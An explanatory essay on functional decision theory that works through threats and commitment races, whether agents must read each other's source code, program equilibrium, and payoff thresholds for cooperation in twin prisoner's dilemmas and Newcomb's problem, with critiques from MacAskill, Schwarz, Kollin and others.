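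The countess could use this method if the baron can foresee how likely she is to pay but not what she will do each time. If she pays 90% of the time, he gains 10 nine times out of ten and loses 100 the other time, so he loses 1 on average per threat. A baron who responds to incentives will leave her alone. If a stubborn one threatens her anyway, she loses 19 on average, instead of the 100 she would lose by never paying. Paying 90% of the time is better for her than always paying unless more than about half of all barons are stubborn. An agent who follows this policy gives in to most of the threats it receives.

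DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that a policy like this solves the whole problem. It works if the other side chooses its best response to your policy. But they may have chosen their policy without letting yours influence them, to avoid being exploited, just as you did. Two updateless agents are then back in a game of Chicken, where each is tempted to drive straight if it expects the other to swerve.

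It doesn't help much if both agents follow the same decision theory. DiGiovanni points out that they can still model the situation differently or start from different beliefs. If they do, then unlike the twins in the prisoner's dilemma, neither can assume that its own choice settles the other's.

Yudkowsky has suggested a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to reach a deal. Each starts from the split it considers fair, say 100 for each side, and then offers to accept a series of worse ones, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other side, then 96 and 98. Every step leaves both with less, so neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness. DiGiovanni accepts that this avoids conflict once both have agreed to it, but thinks an agent might refuse to take part because it expects the other side to back down anyway and fears that agreeing would encourage larger demands by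 removing the risk of a fight.

DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and objects only to overconfident arguments for that conclusion. The closest thing to a solution he mentions is Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves each at least as well off however the bargaining would have gone. For example, the countess might arrange to take a threat to burn some worthless letter as seriously as a threat to reveal the affair. The baron would get his money just as often, and if he carried out the threat, nobody would be hurt. DiGiovanni doesn't consider this a complete solution either.

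People who work on these questions disagree about how hard they are. An April 2025 forum post that links to Kokotajlo's is titled "Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI (artificial superintelligence) can easily solve". A year later, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements.

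## Do they require agents to read each other's source code?

An FDT agent can cooperate with someone without inspecting their mind. She only needs some idea of how she decides and a reason to think that the other person's choice depends on the same reasoning. Readers often think she must also read the other agent's source code, because early writing on these theories describes agents as programs and the best-known results on cooperation concern programs that read each other's code.

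### Where the idea comes from

In the 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai asks readers to imagine being an AI with access to its own source code, *S*, and a record of everything it has observed. Dai reasons that if *S* returned a different output, every program that uses *S* as a subroutine would receive that output. The change would also affect programs that use a different subroutine, as long as it always gives the same output as *S* for the same input. So even in this post, two agents don't need identical code.

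Dai's first example, counterfactual mugging, makes code-reading look more important than it is. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she asks the AI for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the AI $10,000 only if she predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. Dai writes this as a short program in which the predictor receives *S* as an input, and says the AI needs to look inside the predictor's code to work out how accurate she is.

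But only the predictor's accuracy affects the decision. The AI should pay if paying raises the chance that she predicts payment by more than one percentage point, since one percent of $10,000 is the $100 it would lose. The AI could estimate that increase from her methods and record without seeing any code.

The FDT formula refers to the agent's own decision procedure, but she doesn't need a copy of her program. Yudkowsky and Soares allow her model of the world to be just a collection of beliefs and intuitions in her head.

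The cooperation results come from work on program equilibrium. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 forum post that defends a version of FDT, gives a short history. In 2004, Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program, and the programs can read each other's code. At first, cooperation depended on the programs being identical. For example, a program can cooperate if the other's text matches its own, and otherwise defect. This is safe, but an extra space in one of two such programs would make them defect against each other. In 2014, Barasz and colleagues designed programs that can cooperate even if their code differs. Basically, each program looks for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs do cooperate, although it might seem that each would wait for the other forever.

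These results assume that each program can read the other's complete code and that this is the code that will run. The proof-based programs also need enough time to search for proofs. Few real encounters meet these conditions. The results also don't depend on FDT. If Carl, a CDT agent, has to submit a program to play against one that checks for identical code, he will submit a copy of that program, because that causes it to cooperate.

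### What the agent and the predictor need

In Yudkowsky and Soares's account of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the FDT agent starts by thinking that she and her twin follow "the same course of reasoning—this one". She refers to her decision procedure by using it, much as a speaker can say "this sentence" to refer to a sentence without listing its words. She then asks how the reasoning should conclude, and cooperates.

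Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with CDT using the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. The word "the" is one type, but each "the" on a page is a separate token. Fiona, who follows FDT, imagines changing the type, while Carl, who follows CDT, imagines changing only a token, his own act.

A predictor doesn't need a complete copy of Fiona's mind either. The predictor could represent Fiona with a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. One line might be enough, such as "Fiona takes one box if she thinks the forecast came from a model of her". This note covers only one of Fiona's decisions, but it gives the right forecast in Newcomb's problem. It also depends on how Fiona decides, because the predictor would have written something else if Fiona's reasoning led her to take two boxes.

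Two agents can share a decision function without any contact between them or their ancestors. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently work out and adopt the same theory of rational choice.

### How closely must the choices match?

Fiona's partner doesn't have to be a perfect twin. In the 2017 version of the dilemma, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator nothing. Suppose that, because they share their reasoning, the other player's choice matches Fiona's with probability *q*, whichever option she chooses. Cooperating is then worth *q* × $1,000,000. Defecting is worth *q* × $1,000 plus (1 − *q*) × $1,001,000. Cooperating is better if

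$$1{,}000{,}000\,q > 1{,}001{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000\,q$$

which means that *q* must be greater than 0.5005. The threshold in Newcomb's problem is the same. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure, with the twin's cooperation in place of the million dollars in box B.

The threshold is this low because the other player's cooperation is worth 1,000 times what Fiona gains by defecting. Wolfgang Schwarz uses less extreme payoffs in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A prisoner called Twinky and her clone each get 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. Twinky can expect 10 − 9*q* years if she stays silent and 5*q* years if she confesses, so silence is better only if *q* is above about 71%.

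The match between the players' choices has to come from shared reasoning. Suppose half the population has a gene, and people with it cooperate 90% of the time while people without it cooperate 10% of the time. An organiser secretly tests everyone and pairs people with the same result. In 82% of pairs, both players make the same choice. Eve, who follows EDT and doesn't know her own result, uses this 82% as *q* and cooperates. Fiona defects, for the same reason that she smokes in the smoking lesion problem. The output of her decision function has no effect on anybody's genes, so she thinks her partner is 50% likely to cooperate whatever she does. Cooperating is therefore worth $500,000 to her and defecting $501,000.

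### Do FDT agents cooperate with everyone?

FDT agents don't cooperate with everyone, or even with everyone who is willing to cooperate, though some people conclude from the twins that they do. Let *a* be the probability that the other player cooperates if Fiona's function yields "cooperate", and *b* the probability if it yields "defect". With the 2017 payoffs, she cooperates only if *a* is greater than *b* by more than 0.001.

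| The other player | *a* | *b* | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth | Fiona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her exact twin | 100% | 0% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Cooperates |
| Someone whose reasoning leads to the same choice 60% of the time | 60% | 40% | $600,000 | $401,000 | Cooperates |
| A judge of character who is right 90% of the time and cooperates if she expects Fiona to | 90% | 10% | $900,000 | $101,000 | Cooperates |
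| A partner with the same gene | 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | Defects |
| A machine that always cooperates | 100% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Defects |
| Carl, who always defects | 0% | 0% | $0 | $1,000 | Defects |

In the bottom three rows, Fiona's reasoning is the standard argument for defecting, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* sets out: whichever move the other player makes, a player does better by defecting. She takes advantage of the machine that always cooperates, just as Carl would. (If she also wanted the other player to do well, the figures would be different and she might cooperate with a stranger out of kindness.)

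A comment under Dai's post describes a harder case. Two people each design an AI, and the AIs will play a single prisoner's dilemma with their source code hidden from each other. The commenter assumes that the designers themselves would defect in such a game. If so, they should make their AIs defect too, even if this means adding an exception to the AIs' usual decision algorithm.

Under FDT, AIs that can't read each other's code must each estimate how likely the other is to reach the same conclusion for the same reasons. An AI that knows the other designer was trained in the same way as its own might think this quite likely. If it suspects that the other designer added the exception, it has less reason to cooperate.

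### When do two systems compute the same function?

The values of *a* and *b* depend on what else computes Fiona's decision function, or something similar enough to it. Nobody has given a generally accepted rule for deciding which computations qualify, and critics who object to this gap aren't misreading the theory.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the calculator computes a different function, because it reverses the sign of each result. If the sign means "positive" there, the calculator computes the same function in different notation. MacAskill thinks no physical fact about the machines settles which function they compute. If so, whether a predictor is running Fiona's decision function is also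 a matter of interpretation, and what FDT recommends is indeterminate even when the predictor simulates her.

This example has a fairly good answer. In *Pragmatic FDT*, two processes count as equivalent if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one gives the other, so the two calculators are equivalent. A reader's comment under *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* reaches the same conclusion using the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation. In practice, the notation makes no difference to Fiona. If the simulation prints "2" to mean "one box" and the predictor knows this, the box is still full when Fiona chooses one box.

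Relabelling may make too many things equivalent, though. MacAskill points out that, on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once, because its states can be matched to the steps of a computation in many ways. If some part of the US economy happened to match Fiona's decision function, she would have to imagine the economy changing whenever she imagined taking both boxes. A commenter on his essay, evidently Abram Demski, agrees that a successful account must avoid this result, and calls the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

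*Pragmatic FDT* avoids the problem by counting only matches that an agent can find, check and benefit from. The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for processes that match her own decision process, using ordinary methods such as comparing code, trying many inputs, or testing a predictor in randomised trials. She estimates how likely each match is to be real and how much she could gain from it, and departs from CDT only if she expects to do better. Nobody has proposed a match between a brain and the US economy that she could use.

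The match can also be partial. Two negotiators from the same culture might respond to a very low offer the same way but otherwise think quite differently. According to the post, two agents in the same situation may then be right to act differently, because one is better at finding matches.

*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that the gap leaves FDT with no real content. If your algorithm had given a different output, would your brother's have done so too? Would that of an almost exact copy of you? According to the essay, there is probably no fact of the matter, because each algorithm is a mathematical function whose outputs could not have been different. A predictor's model is presumably never exactly the agent's own algorithm, so the essay concludes that FDT gives no clear advice even in Newcomb's problem.

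The essay also rejects the obvious repair of asking how likely other algorithms are to give a certain output, given that yours does. Its counterexample is an algorithm that checks whether you have a lesion and, if you do, damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. That algorithm's output is correlated with yours, so under the repaired theory you shouldn't smoke, although smoking does you no harm. This is a good argument against using correlation between outputs as the test.

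But the claim that FDT never gives advice is too strong. A footnote in the essay makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs always match, which covers exact twins. At the other extreme, nobody thinks that a predictor who looks only at eye colour is computing Fiona's decision function. The objection applies mainly to the cases in between, such as brothers and near-copies, which include most real encounters.

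In a reply under MacAskill's essay, Demski points out that CDT also needs someone to supply a diagram. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the simulation than to learn that the two run on separate computers and have no causal influence on each other. This is plausible for exact copies, but it gives no guidance about brothers.

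Schwarz also asks how much of the function Fiona should imagine changing when she supposes that FDT recommends cooperating in her problem. If she supposes that its recommendations in other problems change too, she might choose an act because of its advantages in a problem she doesn't face. If she supposes that only the recommendation in her own problem changes, even a one-dollar difference between her payoffs and her twin's might mean that the change doesn't apply to her twin.

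### A predictor who goes by nationality

MacAskill also objects that predictors don't need anything like a model of the agent. A predictor might look only at nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Or she might paint the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour, knowing that the agent will find it hard to leave behind. Since neither method involves the agent's algorithm, FDT recommends taking both boxes. He thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory. In his view, that appeal never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her prediction.

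*Pragmatic FDT* accepts the recommendation for the nationality case. A Scot who takes both boxes does best, leaving with $1,001,000, because the predictor has filled box B for her. In reply, Demski concedes that FDT seems to two-box more often than people would like, but doubts that one-boxing is right against such weak prediction methods.

He adds that the correlation might not be merely statistical. Suppose 10% of Scots, including Fiona, grew up with the same fairy tale, and it shapes how they think about the boxes. If her reasoning had led to a different choice, theirs might have too, which would have changed the figures for Scots. But a change among 10% of Scots may not be enough to alter the predictor's forecast.

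Fiona will also rarely be certain how a predictor works. Suppose she thinks that, with probability *w*, the predictor used a 99% accurate model of her, and that otherwise it based its prediction on her nationality. Taking one box makes a full box 98 percentage points more likely if the predictor used the model, and no more likely otherwise. One-boxing gains her *w* × $980,000 on average and costs her $1,000, so she should take one box if *w* is above about 0.1%. With these payoffs, FDT recommends two-boxing much less often than MacAskill suggests.

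This calculation also helps with his complaint that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. He imagines a physical process that gradually becomes more complicated until it counts as a predictor. At some point, a tiny change must switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one, which he finds implausible. Demski replies that every theory that compares expected values has such tipping points. If the dependence grows gradually, the two options are worth almost the same when the advice changes, so the exact point hardly matters. But if the dependence is all or nothing, a tiny change could take one-boxing from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $979,000 better. Yudkowsky and Soares say an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it, which suggests that it comes in degrees, but they don't explain how to measure it.

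### Two agents who follow FDT differently

Even two agents who both try to follow FDT may not be similar enough to cooperate, as Sylvester Kollin explains in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*. No real agent can carry out the theory's calculations in full, so each has to approximate them, and two agents will probably do so in different ways. In Kollin's diagram, an arrow runs from the ideal theory to each agent's approximation, but none runs between the approximations. Each agent therefore treats the other's choice as fixed when she imagines her own approximation giving a different output, and both defect.

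Levinstein and Soares wrote that an FDT agent would cooperate with someone who runs a close approximation of her algorithm. Kollin finds no explanation of why a close approximation is enough. He prefers an evidential version of FDT, in which the agent treats her own output as evidence about the other agent's output. He claims only that, other things being equal, this version is better for anyone who wants similar agents to cooperate reliably.

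Fiona might reply that she and the other agent could happen to use the same approximation. Kollin thinks this is too unlikely to matter, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory. But how likely it must be to justify cooperating depends on the payoffs. In the 2017 version, Fiona should cooperate if the probability is above 0.1%. Twinky needs a probability of about 43%, if she thinks her clone is 50% likely to stay silent when they use different approximations. So Kollin's argument is much stronger for payoffs like Twinky's.

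Another reply is that the prisoner's dilemma is simple enough for both agents to do exactly what the ideal theory recommends, even if they differ on harder problems. Kollin answers that the agents would have to agree exactly on which problems are simple. He treats a decision function as a table of answers to every problem, so two tables that differ in one entry are different functions. A commenter objects that this takes the rules for such diagrams too seriously, since people draw them as practical models of what happens when they decide.

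The commenter seems to be right. Two calculators that give different answers for square roots can still give the same answer to an addition because both add correctly. Dai's post also allows for this, since Dai counts a subroutine as logically related to *S* even if their outputs match on only some inputs.

Kollin's problem is also less serious for Newcomb's predictor. The predictor may be modelling Fiona herself, including how Fiona approximates FDT, and the forecast then depends on that approximation.

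### Applying the theory to people

People can't look up their own decision functions, and no two people reason in exactly the same way. Someone applying FDT has to judge whether, if she had reached a different conclusion, another person would have chosen or predicted differently. She then has to weigh the size of that difference against the stakes.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim, for example, that FDT agents form successful voting coalitions. Suppose that a plan for a village clinic is 200 votes behind, and 300 supporters are still deciding whether to go out in the rain to vote. Carl stays at home because his vote won't change the result. If all 300 reason as Fiona does, she votes, because they will all make the same decision and the plan passes only if they vote. But if 250 of them always vote, or never do, the other 50 can't change the result, and FDT gives Fiona no reason to vote. She would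 have to guess how many of her neighbours are deciding the way she does, and whether to count those who weigh slightly different reasons.

A rough guess may be good enough when the other person's cooperation is worth far more than the gain from defecting, but it often won't be with payoffs like Twinky's. Two old friends who have discussed such problems for years might reasonably think their choices are 80% likely to match because they reason alike. Two strangers who have each read an article about FDT have much less reason to think so. A stranger's claim to follow FDT is weak evidence, since someone who planned to defect would also benefit from making it.
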